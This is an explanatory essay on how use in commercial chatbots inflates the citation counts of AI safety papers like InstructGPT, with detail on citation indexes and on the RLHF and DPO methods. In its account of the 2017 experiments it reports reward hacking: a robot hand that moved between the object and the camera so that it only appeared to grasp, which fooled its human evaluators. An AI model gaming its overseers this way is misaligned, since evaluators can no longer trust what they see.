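# How use for capabilities inflates the citation counts of AI safety papers

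## What a citation count records, and how safety work is told apart from capabilities work

AI safety research is work meant to reduce the risks from artificial intelligence systems. People who fund it or do it often want to know which papers mattered, and the most convenient measure is the citation count. This is the number of later works recorded as citing a paper in an index, a database of publications and their reference lists. The measure has a particular problem in this field because some of the most cited safety papers introduced methods that companies then adopted to improve their AI products, and many of the researchers who cite those papers don't work on safety.

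The standard example is the InstructGPT paper, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022). Ouyang, Wu and colleagues trained GPT-3, OpenAI's language model, to follow instructions by using people's judgements of its answers. A language model is a program that has learned from a large body of text to predict what comes next, and fine-tuning means training it further on a smaller set of chosen examples. The paper's stated purpose is alignment, which means getting a model to do what people intend, and a note on its first page describes the work as a joint project of OpenAI's Alignment team.

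In June 2026 the paper by Ouyang and colleagues had 18,387 citations in *Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems*, a web listing of papers from the machine learning conference of that name (NeurIPS), with links to the index Semantic Scholar. It ranked fourth in a table whose oldest entries date from 2019, behind the GPT-3 paper (54,053), a paper on the programming library PyTorch (49,641) and one on generating images (27,025), none of them about safety. Two months earlier, a page drawing on a different index, OpenAlex, had listed 4,260 citations for the paper by Ouyang and colleagues. Both sites copied their figures from the indexes. A third site, which didn't name its index, gave 19,484 in May 2026. The paper's citations did not quadruple between April and June, so the difference must come from how they were counted.

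### How an index arrives at a number

Borrego and Urbano (2025), in *OpenAlex*, trace citation indexes back to 1963, when Eugene Garfield's Science Citation Index covered 613 journals. Today's indexes cover hundreds of millions of works, and software does nearly all the counting. It must obtain each work's reference list and identify the paper that each entry refers to.

Semantic Scholar, which the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) runs, relies heavily on data extracted from the papers themselves. *The Semantic Scholar Open Data Platform* (Kinney, Anastasiades and colleagues, 2023) describes a system that takes in records from more than 50 sources, including publishers, preprint servers and the institute's own web crawler. Those records usually hold little beyond title, authors, venue and date, so the software extracts the bibliography from each PDF. It then looks for each entry in the database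 by approximate matching on title and authors. A separate model finds records with similar titles and merges those that are versions of one paper, which matters because authors often change a title between preprint and publication.

OpenAlex, a free index that the nonprofit OurResearch launched in 2022, relies more on records that others supply. According to its help page *Citations*, it takes reference lists from sources such as Crossref, where publishers deposit data about their papers, and can also read the PDF if the work is open access. It matches references by DOI, a permanent identifier for a publication, or, less reliably, by other details if there is no DOI. OpenAlex does not count a citation if the cited work is missing from its database or the matching fails.

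OpenAlex is missing many references. In November 2025 Borrego and Urbano found 173.5 million OpenAlex records with no references, 64% of the standard database. They also report a comparison of 16.8 million recent publications, for which OpenAlex held 586 million references and the commercial index Web of Science held 725 million. But that shortfall of about a fifth is far too small to explain a fourfold gap.

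A likelier cause is that OpenAlex keeps separate records for the preprint, conference and journal versions of a paper, which splits its citations among them. Li, Jin and colleagues (2026) point this out in *Horizontal and Longitudinal Comparisons Among AI Subfields*. Their example is "Attention Is All You Need", the 2017 paper that introduced the transformer, the design behind most current language models, which has 206,819 citations in Google Scholar and 6,466 in OpenAlex, a ratio of 32 to 1. The InstructGPT paper (Ouyang and colleagues) also came out as a preprint before it appeared at NeurIPS. Its 4,260 citations come from the OpenAlex record for the preprint, so they may well leave out citations to the conference version.

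Other papers' citation counts also differ between the two indexes. *Who is leading in AI?* (2023), a comparison of research by large companies, matched 42,255 papers across the indexes in October 2023. Semantic Scholar's counts were on average 1.9 times as high as OpenAlex's. The ratio was about 1.5 for Intel and IBM, 3.6 for the laboratory DeepMind, and 4.2 for OpenAI. InstructGPT's ratio, from the 2026 figures, is 4.3. The comparison does not show which index is more accurate, because Semantic Scholar may match references better or may count some of them twice. The choice of index matters most for DeepMind and OpenAI, which wrote several of the best-known safety papers.

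Citation counts can also change without any new papers being written. OpenAlex gained at least 151 million references, an increase of 7.61%, between two snapshots taken five weeks apart in spring 2024, according to *Reference Coverage Analysis of OpenAlex compared to Web of Science and Scopus* (2024). Errors in matching references to papers sometimes inflate a count. While analysing publications from Stockholm University, Schubert (2025) found a psychology article with 1,787 citations in OpenAlex and 30 to 40 elsewhere (*Publications with many more citations in OpenAlex than in other databases*). Most of the articles listed as citing it were on unrelated topics, and those he checked did not have it in their reference lists.

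A citation count therefore means little without its index and date. Rank within a single index is more reliable. Paper Digest, a service that ranks papers by influence, placed the paper by Ouyang and colleagues first among NeurIPS 2022 papers in its March 2026 edition, and the paper also leads the 2022 entries in the listing that links to Semantic Scholar. Its exact citation count is uncertain but very large for a machine learning paper.

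### Citations as evidence of quality

Even an exact citation count only counts mentions, and it takes a further argument to show that mentions are evidence of anything valuable. The classic argument, from the sociologist Robert Merton, is that scholars cite work they have found useful, so citations record usefulness. Thelwall, Kousha and colleagues (2022), in *In which fields are citations indicators of research quality?*, list some reasons this doesn't always hold. Researchers also cite to fill in background, to refute, or to show that their own method does better, and they favour friends, editors and scholars they already know. One reply is that these effects average out over many papers. That may justify using citations to compare whole universities, but it gives much less support for using them to judge a single paper.

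*Citations, citation indicators, and research quality* (Aksnes, Langfeldt and Wouters, 2019) divides research quality into soundness, originality, scientific value and value to society. After reviewing the theory and evidence, it concludes that citations reflect scientific impact and relevance, with important limitations, and that there is no evidence that they reflect the other qualities.

Later evidence is slightly more favourable to citation counts as a measure of quality. Thelwall and colleagues used grades from the UK's 2021 national research assessment, in which more than 1,000 experts graded work for originality, significance and rigour. They compared the grades of 87,739 journal articles with citation counts adjusted for field and year. Grades rose with citations in all 34 fields, with correlations from 0.1 (very weak) to 0.5 (strong for such studies; 1 would be a perfect match).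 But no field had a citation level above which every article was excellent. Because a single grade covers all three qualities, significance could explain the correlation while rigour contributes nothing. And in 11 of the 34 panels, assessors who disagreed could consult citation data, which makes the test slightly circular.

Machine learning researchers publish mainly at conferences, where the link looks even weaker. For accepted papers at ICLR, another large machine learning conference, the correlation between reviewers' scores and the logarithm of monthly citations was 0.15, according to *Automatic Evaluation Metrics for Artificially Generated Scientific Research* (2025). For NeurIPS papers from 2021 to 2023, it was about 0.1 or slightly less. Squaring these correlations shows that the scores account for roughly 2% and 1% of the variation in citations. *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review*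 (2021) followed up on papers that NeurIPS accepted in 2014 and found no significant correlation between quality scores and later citations. The reviewers' separate rating of likely impact had a correlation of only 0.16 with citations.

These numbers probably understate the connection. They cover only accepted papers, which leaves out the bottom of the quality range, and reviewers' ratings are an unreliable measure of quality. When two NeurIPS committees rated the same papers for impact, their scores correlated at just 0.27. Still, *Automatic Evaluation Metrics for Artificially Generated Scientific Research* gives one possible explanation for why the connection isn't stronger, and it applies directly to safety papers. Some research fields are more popular than others, and popularity can raise a paper's citations whatever its quality. A paper on how to train chatbots, for example, has probably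 had a great many potential citers since 2022.

Some evidence suggests that citation counts partly reflect soundness. *Does the Market of Citations Reward Reproducible Work?* (2022) found that citations were either unrelated to replication or positively correlated with it, contrary to the suspicion that results which fail to replicate attract more citations. In machine learning, citations were also positively correlated with code sharing. But shared code makes a method easier to reuse, so the extra citations may reflect convenience rather than soundness.

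No study of this kind can be decisive because research quality is unobservable, as Traag (2025) argues in a review of the field. Researchers can only compare citations with other imperfect signs of quality, such as a panel's grade or a successful replication. On present evidence, citations track attention and use reasonably well, but they track expert opinion of quality only weakly. Nobody has shown that they track value to society, which includes safety value, the extent to which a paper helps make AI systems less dangerous. Careers still depend on citation counts. Ai2, which makes Semantic Scholar, calls citations "the currency of scientific reputation" in *Making AI citations count with Asta*.

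### Four tests for calling a paper safety work

Judging whether a citation count reflects a paper's value to safety requires some idea of what makes a paper safety work. Safety is usually contrasted with capabilities, meaning what an AI system can do, such as reasoning, coding or following instructions, whether or not it is safe. This distinction is hard to apply to the InstructGPT paper, whose title is about following instructions. A reader could classify a paper by its authors' motive, its topic, its results or its later use, and for InstructGPT these give different answers.

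A paper is safety-motivated if its authors state, in it or elsewhere, that they wrote it to reduce risks from AI systems. The InstructGPT paper meets this test, or nearly does. Ouyang and colleagues write that they want to increase the positive impact of language models by training them to do what a given set of people want. They warn that failures of alignment could have more severe consequences in the longer term, and they cite Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, a book about the dangers of machines that surpass human intelligence. The test is easy to apply, since it only requires reading what the authors wrote, but it can classify identical work differently. In a footnote, the InstructGPT team acknowledge that companies commonly fine-tune models on human data, but they say those companies want good performance on their own use case, not progress in aligning general-purpose models. Two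 teams could therefore run the same code on the same data, and the test would count only one team's work as safety research.

Classifying the paper by topic is harder. The InstructGPT team wanted a model that is helpful, honest and harmless. Most people would count honesty and harmlessness as safety, but helpfulness, in the sense of getting the user's task done, is hard to distinguish from a capability. The whole paper is about alignment in its own broad sense of the word, but a reader who reserves "alignment" for keeping very powerful systems under human control would see a paper about making a product more pleasant to use. Automatic subject labels do not help much either. The page with the OpenAlex count lists Ouyang and colleagues' paper under computer science, language model, reinforcement learning, "set (abstract data type)" and "simple (philosophy)", but not under safety.

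Raters preferred the largest InstructGPT model's answers to the original GPT-3's about 85% of the time, a large gain in usefulness. InstructGPT also gave truthful and informative answers about twice as often as GPT-3 on TruthfulQA, a benchmark (a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, for comparing models) that tests whether a model repeats common falsehoods. But Ouyang and colleagues found no significant improvement on two benchmarks for social bias, and when they instructed the models to be as biased as possible, InstructGPT produced more toxic text than GPT-3 models of the same size. InstructGPT was better at following instructions, and whether that makes it safer depends on who gives them.

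Later use of the InstructGPT paper's method does not clearly mark the paper as capabilities work. The method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), trains a model to score well under a reward learned from human judgements. *Who is leading in AI?* includes RLHF in a list of 26 key innovations behind large language models, along with the transformer and tricks for faster training. The list's compilers chose language models because they thought these were behind the most impressive capabilities of the time, and they were not trying to sort safe from unsafe. But the InstructGPT team also hoped for wide use. They worried that developers might not adopt a safety method with a high "alignment tax", meaning one that greatly reduced a model's performance. On that view, adoption by companies is partly the point, and a company that uses RLHF to build a commercial chatbot may be doing what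 the safety researchers wanted.

A paper can also fail the test of motive but pass the test of later use. For example, a mathematician with no thought of AI risk might prove a theorem that safety researchers later depend on. We don't need to decide which test is correct, as long as each argument uses the same one throughout. The argument "This is a safety paper, and it has 18,000 citations, so safety research is influential" switches tests if the paper counts as safety work because of its motive but the citations come from people with other purposes.

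Of the four, only later use feeds directly into a citation count. Motive, topic and results are fixed on the day of publication and affect the count only if they lead someone to cite the paper. An index adds up every kind of use. It counts a safety citation, which comes from a work that uses or discusses the paper in order to make AI safer, the same as a capabilities citation, which comes from a work that uses the paper to build or measure a more capable or more useful system. A very high count therefore doesn't show why a safety-motivated paper was cited. InstructGPT's 18,387 citations might be due to its authors' concern about risk, to growing interest in alignment, to the strength of its safety results, or to thousands of people who were building language models and had to explain how they had trained them.

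## How learning from human preferences became a standard way to train chatbots

InstructGPT's training method, RLHF, was developed on simulated robots and old video games. Reinforcement learning trains a program, called an agent, by trial and error. The agent acts, a rule turns the outcome into a number (the reward), and training makes the actions that led to high rewards more likely. In a video game, the score can serve as the reward. But Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) point out in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* that nobody knows how to write a good rule for cleaning a table or scrambling an egg. A simple approximation will often produce an agent that earns a high reward without doing what its designers wanted.

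The team, from OpenAI, DeepMind and Google Brain, connect this problem to worries about a mismatch between human values and the objectives of AI systems, citing Bostrom's *Superintelligence*. They write that enabling people to communicate their real objectives to agents would be a significant step towards addressing those worries. The paper is therefore safety-motivated, but its opening paragraph also makes a capabilities case for the method. Reinforcement learning had succeeded mainly where the reward was easy to specify, and getting past that limit "could increase the reach of machine learning more broadly".

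The companies' announcements put more weight on safety. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) presents the algorithm as a step towards safe AI systems and as representative of its safety team's work. *Learning through human feedback* (Leike, Martic and Legg, 2017) introduces it as the first result of a collaboration between DeepMind and OpenAI on technical AI safety.

### Turning comparisons into a reward

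Other researchers had already trained agents on human ratings and rankings. The 2017 paper's contribution was scale. A modern agent may need thousands of hours of experience, far more than anyone can watch and judge. Christiano and colleagues therefore trained a second network, the reward model, to predict people's judgements, and used its predictions as the reward. Three processes run at the same time:

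1. The agent acts, and an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts it to earn more of the predicted reward.
2. The software picks pairs of clips from the agent's recent behaviour, each one to two seconds long, and a person marks the better clip in each pair. The person can also call a tie or decline to compare them.
3. A separate training process adjusts the reward model to fit all the comparisons collected so far.

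People only compare clips because the team found that they do this more consistently than they give scores. The reward model does produce a score for every step of a clip, however. If the scores in the first clip add up to R₁ and those in the second to R₂, the predicted probability that a person prefers the first is:

P(clip 1 preferred) = exp(R₁) / [exp(R₁) + exp(R₂)]

This is the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 for deriving scores from paired comparisons. Only the difference between R₁ and R₂ matters. Training then minimises a loss, which measures how badly the predictions fit the human answers. For one comparison it is:

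loss = −[μ₁ log P(clip 1 preferred) + μ₂ log P(clip 2 preferred)]

If the person chose clip 1, μ₁ is 1 and μ₂ is 0. If the person chose clip 2, the values are reversed, and for a tie both are 0.5. The total loss is the sum over all comparisons.

If the scores add up to 2 for the first clip and 1 for the second, the predicted probability that a person prefers the first is 7.39 / (7.39 + 2.72), or 0.73. If the person chooses the first clip, the loss is −log 0.73, about 0.31, and training widens the gap between the two scores a little. If the person chooses the second, the loss is −log 0.27, about 1.31, and training pushes the scores nearly three times as strongly in the opposite direction.

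With this formula, a careless click can produce a large loss. If the scores differ by 10 and the person clicks the wrong option, the loss is 10. The team therefore assumed a 10% chance that a person answers at random, which caps the loss from a single mistake at about 3. They also trained several reward models on different samples of the data, averaged their outputs, and sent people the pairs on which the models disagreed most. Choosing pairs this way made results worse on some tasks.

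### Robots, Atari games and a backflip

In the main experiments, the researchers used the true reward only to measure the agent's performance and never gave it to the agent. In the other experiments, no true reward existed, so they judged the agent's behaviour by eye.

| Task | Human comparisons | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Eight simulated robotics tasks | 700 per task | Nearly as good as training on the true reward |
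| Seven Atari games | 5,500 per game | Substantial learning on most, equal or better on some |
| Simulated robot doing backflips | 900 | Consistent backflips, landing upright |
| Simulated robot running on one leg | 800 | Learned in under an hour |
| Keeping level with other cars in the game Enduro | About 1,300 | Almost exactly level for much of the time |

The robotics results with human feedback come from a single run per task, and one of the authors supplied the feedback for two of the tasks. The Atari results varied a lot between games. In Enduro, the agent trained on human feedback did better than the one trained on the game's score, because people rewarded any progress towards passing other cars. In Qbert, the agent trained on human feedback never learned to beat the first level, and Leike and colleagues wrote that the system failed to work at all on Qbert and Breakout.

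Learning from human preferences is useful for training behaviour that is easy to recognise but hard to define, such as a backflip. OpenAI reported that its researchers spent two hours writing a reward function for a backflip by hand, and the result was less elegant than a flip trained on less than an hour of human judgements. The preprint of *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017) estimates that an Atari experiment cost about $25 for computing and, at the US minimum wage, about $36 for the labour of making 5,000 comparisons. These low costs made the method practical for anyone who wanted an agent to do something hard to specify, whatever their reason.

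The experiments also produced failures of more interest to safety researchers. When the team collected comparisons only at the start of training, the agent sometimes learned to keep a Pong rally going forever, which avoided losing points but never won any. In another experiment, a robot hand that was supposed to grasp an object moved between the object and the camera, so it only appeared to grasp it. The human evaluators approved, and training reinforced the trick. OpenAI fixed that case by adding lines to the picture that made depth easier to judge. In general, though, the agent's performance was limited by how well its evaluators could tell good behaviour from bad.

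### From clips to text

Two years later, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) applied the method to GPT-2, the predecessor of GPT-3, in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*. Their version had 774 million parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model, whose count is a rough measure of its size. In *Fine-Tuning GPT-2 from Human Preferences*, OpenAI still gave safety as its motive, describing the aim as moving safety techniques closer to "machines talking to humans".

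People now picked the best of four pieces of text instead of the better of two clips. The team trained the language model with PPO (proximal policy optimization), a reinforcement learning algorithm that many later projects also used. They borrowed another ingredient from earlier work, a penalty for drifting away from the original model. For a prompt x and an answer y, the reward became:

R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β log[π(y|x) / ρ(y|x)]

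Here r is the reward model's score, π(y|x) is the probability the model in training gives the answer, ρ(y|x) is the probability the original model gave it, and β sets the strength of the penalty. With β at 0.1, an answer that has become 20 times as likely loses 0.3 from its score. The penalty keeps the text coherent and close to the kind the reward model was trained on, because a reward model can be badly wrong about text unlike its training data.

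The method needed little data for simple matters of style. After the model was trained on 5,000 comparisons, people preferred its cheerful or vividly descriptive continuations to the original model's in 86 to 88% of cases. Summarising was harder. With 60,000 comparisons, labellers (the people paid to compare answers) preferred the model's summaries to human-written ones 96% of the time for posts from the website Reddit and 84% of the time for news articles. But the model was copying whole sentences from the source, and labellers liked the first three sentences of the article even better.

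Ziegler and colleagues suspected that labellers were checking for copying as a quick way to confirm that a summary was accurate. The copied summaries were accurate, but the researchers had wanted something better and didn't notice the problem while they were collecting the data. The reward model had learned what labellers did under time pressure. A similar problem had arisen with the robot hand, where it was easier to see.

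In the follow-up, *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues fixed much of this by managing the labellers more closely. They collected comparisons in large batches, gave labellers regular feedback and answered their questions in a shared chat room. Labellers then agreed with the researchers 77% of the time, about as often as the researchers agreed with one another (73%). People preferred the summaries of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained using 64,832 comparisons to human-written ones 61% of the time. For a model about ten times the size, trained only to imitate human summaries, the figure was 43%.

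Some of that success came from the length of the summaries. Labellers tended to prefer longer ones, and according to OpenAI's *Learning to summarize with human feedback*, the models converged on the longest length allowed. Adjusting for length lowered the preference for the trained models by about 5 percentage points, but people still preferred the larger model, with 6.7 billion parameters, about 65% of the time.

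Stiennon and colleagues say they developed their methods partly because of longer-term concerns about AI systems that don't do what people want. They argue that a summariser's invented facts are fairly harmless and easy to catch, but that the mistakes of more powerful systems will probably be subtler and more dangerous. Even a company that ignored these concerns could see that human feedback improved the summaries more than making the model ten times larger did.

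### InstructGPT

Ouyang and colleagues wanted a model that would follow almost any written instruction, not only requests for summaries. They trained GPT-3 in three stages with the help of about 40 contractors.

In the first stage, contractors wrote good answers to about 13,000 prompts (the texts a user sends to a model), and the team fine-tuned GPT-3 to imitate them. In the second, contractors ranked between four and nine answers to each of about 33,000 prompts. This yielded far more comparisons than prompts, since a ranking of nine answers contains 36 pairs. The team trained a reward model of 6 billion parameters on these comparisons, using essentially the same loss as in 2017 but with answers instead of clips. In the third stage, the team used PPO to train the language model to score well under the reward model on about 31,000 further prompts, which needed no human labels. The team kept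 the penalty for drifting, this time from the model produced in the first stage.

Most of the prompts came from customers of OpenAI's API, the service through which outside developers use its models. The customers had typed them into a web page for trying out earlier versions of InstructGPT, where a notice told them that OpenAI might train on what they wrote. Contractors had to write the earliest prompts, because customers rarely gave plain GPT-3 direct instructions. Of the customer prompts, 45.6% asked the model to generate text, such as a short story. Open questions made up 12.4%, brainstorming 11.2% and chat 8.4%. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that they were therefore partly aligning the model to what OpenAI's customers considered valuable.

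In the main results, labellers preferred the answers of the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those of the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. The largest InstructGPT beat plain GPT-3 in about 85% of comparisons, and in 71% when GPT-3's prompt included examples of the task. It also won 78 to 79% of comparisons with versions of GPT-3 fine-tuned on two large public collections of language tasks. Those collections consist largely of tasks that a program can mark, such as classification, but OpenAI's customers mostly wanted help with other kinds of tasks.

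These win rates mainly measure which model gives customers better answers. They also partly reflect safety, because the team told labellers to put truthfulness and harmlessness first when judging the final models, though labellers had put helpfulness first during training. But most customers were asking for stories and ideas, and apart from made-up facts, the team found harmful content, such as violence or bad advice, too rarely in this test to establish any difference between the models. The team had earlier asked labellers whether an answer was potentially harmful, but dropped the question because it took too much guessing about how someone would use the text. One of the replacement questions was whether the answer would be inappropriate coming from a customer assistant, which any company with a chatbot would want to know anyway.

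Results on truthfulness are relevant both to customers, who dislike invented facts, and to people who worry about deceptive or unreliable AI. On tasks where the answer should use only information in the prompt, such as summarising, InstructGPT made things up 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. On TruthfulQA, most InstructGPT models improved on GPT-3, but the smallest did slightly worse than a GPT-3 model of its size.

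Toxicity is more clearly a safety question, and the gains there were small. When a prompt asked for respectful language, InstructGPT produced about 25% fewer toxic answers than GPT-3. Without that request, the advantage disappeared. Since InstructGPT was also more toxic than GPT-3 when told to be biased, the simplest explanation is that the training had taught it to follow instructions. Ouyang and colleagues write that perhaps their models' greatest limitation is that they usually follow instructions even when doing so could cause harm.

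RLHF also made the model worse at some standard tests, including reading comprehension and French-to-English translation. This was the alignment tax that the team had worried about. They reduced it by mixing some of GPT-3's original training text into the third stage. InstructGPT then did better than GPT-3 on HellaSwag, a test of common sense, but still did worse on two reading tests and on translation. These scores mattered for safety as well as for the product, because the team worried that an alignment tax would discourage adoption.

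The method took little computing compared with training GPT-3, which had used 3,640 petaflop/s-days (one petaflop/s-day is a quadrillion operations a second for a day). For the largest InstructGPT model, the imitation stage took 4.9 petaflop/s-days and reinforcement learning took 60, or 1.6% of GPT-3's total. Ouyang and colleagues concluded that, at least for their customers' tasks, investing more in alignment was a better use of money than training larger models. This gave companies that sell language models a strong commercial reason to adopt the method, whether or not they were interested in AI risk.

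In January 2022, OpenAI made InstructGPT the default model on its API after more than a year of trials with customers, as Axios' *An AI to follow instructions* (2022) reported. OpenAI called this the first time it had applied its alignment research to its product.

### ChatGPT and a simpler recipe

ChatGPT followed at the end of that year. OpenAI (2022) said it had trained the chatbot with the same methods as InstructGPT and slightly different data. Human trainers wrote whole conversations, playing both the user and the assistant, and OpenAI mixed these with the InstructGPT data. Trainers then ranked alternative replies from conversations with the chatbot, and OpenAI used those rankings to train the reward model. The underlying model came from the GPT-3.5 series and had finished training early in 2022. Jan Leike, who co-wrote the 2017 paper and helped lead the InstructGPT team, later said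 that ChatGPT wasn't fundamentally more capable than OpenAI's earlier models. He said the company had made it easier to use and better aligned with what people wanted.

OpenAI credited RLHF with substantially reducing harmful and untruthful outputs, but it also listed faults that came from the training. ChatGPT was often too wordy, partly because trainers preferred longer answers that looked more comprehensive, as labellers had preferred longer summaries in 2020. It also sometimes stated falsehoods convincingly, which was hard to fix because reinforcement learning had no source of truth, only people's opinions of the answers.

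The recipe was difficult to implement. PPO needs a separate reward model, a copy of the original model for the penalty, and another network that estimates future reward. The model being trained must also keep generating new answers, and the process is often unstable. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) introduced DPO, a method that avoids most of these difficulties by training the language model directly on the comparisons, without a separate reward model or reinforcement learning.

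It rests on a short piece of algebra. RLHF looks for the model that earns the most reward after the penalty for drifting, and mathematicians already knew the exact solution to that problem. Writing π_ref for the model at the start of this training, the best possible model gives each answer the probability:

π(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

In other words, take the starting probability, raise it for answers with high rewards, and rescale everything so that the probabilities add up to 1. Z(x) does the rescaling. Computing it means adding up over every possible answer, which is far too expensive, so on its own the formula is of little practical use. But it also works backwards, giving the reward in terms of the model:

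r(x, y) = β log[π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)] + β log Z(x)

Rafailov and colleagues put this into the Bradley–Terry formula. That formula depends only on the difference between two rewards, and both answers respond to the same prompt, so the Z terms cancel. For a preferred answer y₊ and a rejected answer y₋, this leaves:

loss = −log σ( β log[π(y₊|x) / π_ref(y₊|x)] − β log[π(y₋|x) / π_ref(y₋|x)] )

The function σ turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. The loss is the same kind that trained the 2017 reward model, except that the scores now come from the language model's own probabilities. At the start of training the two models are identical, so the difference is zero, σ gives 0.5, and the loss is 0.69. With β at 0.1, doubling the probability of the preferred answer and halving that of the rejected one lowers the loss to 0.63.

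On Reddit summaries, with GPT-4 as the judge, DPO's output beat the human-written summary about 61% of the time, against 57% for PPO. Human judges also preferred DPO's summaries to PPO's, 58% of the time. This was modest evidence that DPO was better, since the largest models had only 6 billion parameters. For dialogue, the team couldn't get a publicly available PPO model to beat Pythia-2.8B, a language model without any fine-tuning, so they compared DPO with a rough substitute for PPO.

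DPO matched PPO with much less work, which was enough to open preference training to people who couldn't have run the full PPO process. It can reuse published comparisons collected by others, and Rafailov and colleagues barely had to tune it. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) also attributes its appeal to simpler implementation and more stable training. The DPO paper mentions safety, alongside performance and controllability, as a benefit of good control over a model's behaviour. But its first example of why such control is useful is a coding assistant that should write like the best programmers in its training data.

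### Preference training in 2025 and 2026

Developers now also train models with rewards that need no human opinion. For example, a program can often check the answer to a maths problem or test a piece of code. Preference training remains useful for everything a program can't check this way, including tone, clarity and most advice.

Exactly how much the strongest commercial models learn from human preferences is difficult to establish. In *Claude Fable 5*, Anthropic describes the training data for two of its 2026 models as a proprietary mix of public internet text, public and private datasets, and synthetic data, so outsiders can't count the human comparisons. The company's report on Claude Opus 5, another 2026 model, has a section on crowd workers directly after the one on training data, so paid human labour evidently still plays some part.

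*Rufus-Air* (2026), which documents the training of an open language model, includes an RLHF stage that involved no new human labelling. Its developers downloaded a public reward model and trained against its scores. Any human judgement that reaches a model trained this way comes from comparisons that other people collected for other purposes. For prompts, the developers used HH-RLHF, a public dataset from Anthropic's work on helpful and harmless assistants, which Rafailov and colleagues had also used for their dialogue experiments. When they tried a more varied set of prompts, the reward model had trouble scoring the answers reliably, and the language model got worse at scientific reasoning and following instructions. They also subtracted points for length, presumably because reward models still tend to favour long answers.

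By November 2026 the method had also reached textbooks for other sciences. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) teaches the sequence that InstructGPT made familiar: fine-tune the model, train a reward model on human comparisons, then apply PPO. It describes the reward model as a way to reduce the cost of human feedback and gives three references for RLHF.

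## Why product use multiplies a paper's citations

Anyone who writes about training a language model with RLHF needs a reference for the method, whatever their reason for using it. Several papers can serve, and the best known are all among the most cited of their year. According to the listing *Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems*, which uses Semantic Scholar counts from June 2026, InstructGPT had 18,387 citations, and the paper that introduced DPO had 7,231 after only three years. Only one other NeurIPS paper from 2023 had more than the DPO paper. The listing doesn't go back to 2017, but Paper Digest's March 2026 ranking places *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* 15th among NeurIPS papers from 2017.

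InstructGPT and DPO are also the only papers in the listing's top twenty that have much to do with safety, and both describe ways to train chatbots. None of the twenty is about interpretability (working out what goes on inside a model), although it is the most common safety topic at the leading machine learning conferences. So general interest in safety probably doesn't lift papers into the top twenty.

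### The size of the field that cites

A paper's expected citation count is a sum over fields:

expected citations = Σ (papers in the field × share of those papers that cite it)

AI safety is a small field. ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS accepted 55,794 papers from 2019 to 2026, not counting NeurIPS 2026. Researchers used a language model to classify all of them by title and abstract, and it labelled 2,328 (4.2%) as AI safety.

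Now imagine a safety-motivated paper from before 2019 whose method has become standard in commercial products. Suppose that 40% of the safety papers cite it, and 5% of all the others. Both rates are invented, but they show how the sum behaves:

- safety papers: 2,328 × 0.40 ≈ 931 citations
- other papers: 53,466 × 0.05 ≈ 2,673 citations

The total is about 3,600 citations, and only 26% of them come from safety papers, even though a safety paper is eight times as likely as any other paper to cite the work. If no company had adopted the method, 0.2% of papers outside safety might cite the work, instead of 5%. The total would then be about 1,040, with 90% from safety papers. Product use therefore makes the count about three and a half times as high, while the number of citations from safety papers stays the same.

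A small change in the citation rate outside safety affects a paper's total far more than a large change within safety. One more percentage point among non-safety papers adds about 535 citations, compared with 23 among safety papers. Even if every safety paper cited the work, most of its citations would come from outside safety once 4.4% of the other papers cited it.

The balance also shifts over time because safety research has grown so fast. With the same two invented rates in every year, the imaginary paper would collect these citations:

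| Year | Accepted papers | Safety papers | Citations from safety papers | Citations from other papers | Safety share of citations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 2,701 | 9 | 4 | 135 | 3% |
| 2020 | 3,669 | 26 | 10 | 182 | 5% |
| 2021 | 4,674 | 31 | 12 | 232 | 5% |
| 2022 | 4,998 | 48 | 19 | 248 | 7% |
| 2023 | 6,619 | 101 | 40 | 326 | 11% |
| 2024 | 8,905 | 370 | 148 | 427 | 26% |
| 2025 | 12,249 | 744 | 298 | 575 | 34% |
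| 2026 (without NeurIPS) | 11,979 | 999 | 400 | 549 | 42% |

In reality, the outside rate for a paper on RLHF must have been much lower in 2019, when hardly anyone was training chatbots this way. But the table still shows that a paper can get a growing share of its citations from safety research while its use in products also grows.

The 26% is not an estimate of the share of safety citations, even for the imaginary paper, because both groups of papers are mixed. The 53,466 other papers include capabilities work, but also research on fairness, truthfulness and reliability, some of which would cite an RLHF paper to make models safer. Among the safety papers, 457 fall under "alignment training", the second-largest topic after interpretability. A paper that proposes a better version of DPO could easily be counted there, even if its only result is a more helpful chatbot. Most of the safety papers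 also come from outside the dedicated safety community, since only about 600 have a confirmed link to a safety organisation or funder on the list that the researchers checked.

The three conferences are also only part of the literature. InstructGPT has 18,387 citations, and if they all came from these conferences, 41% of the papers accepted there from 2022 onwards would have to cite it, which is hard to believe. Much of its count probably comes from preprints, journals, other conferences and other sciences. Safety work may well be rarer there than at the machine learning conferences, which would lower the safety share further. Safety researchers also publish a good deal as blog posts, which citation indexes generally don't count.

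People who track safety research noticed the problem before chatbots made it so large. In 2020 the *TAI Safety Bibliographic Database*, a list of research on the safety of very powerful future AI, warned that borderline safety papers with wider audiences can dominate citation counts.

### Before and after ChatGPT

If product use raises citations, the 2017 paper by Christiano and colleagues should have gained many after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. In one respect, this is a better test than comparing the paper with others, because its text hasn't changed since 2017, so its quality can't explain a change in how many people cite it.

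OpenAlex publicly lists the number of citations a work received in each of the last ten years, which in 2026 goes back to 2017. If a paper has separate records for its preprint and conference version, their yearly counts have to be added together for a fair history.

The harder part is estimating how often a paper would have been cited without ChatGPT. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (Gnewuch and Ruas, 2025) found that citations to AI papers typically peak two years after publication and then decline steeply. A typical paper from 2017 would have peaked around 2019 and been well below that peak by the end of 2022, so even a constant citation rate after that would be unusual.

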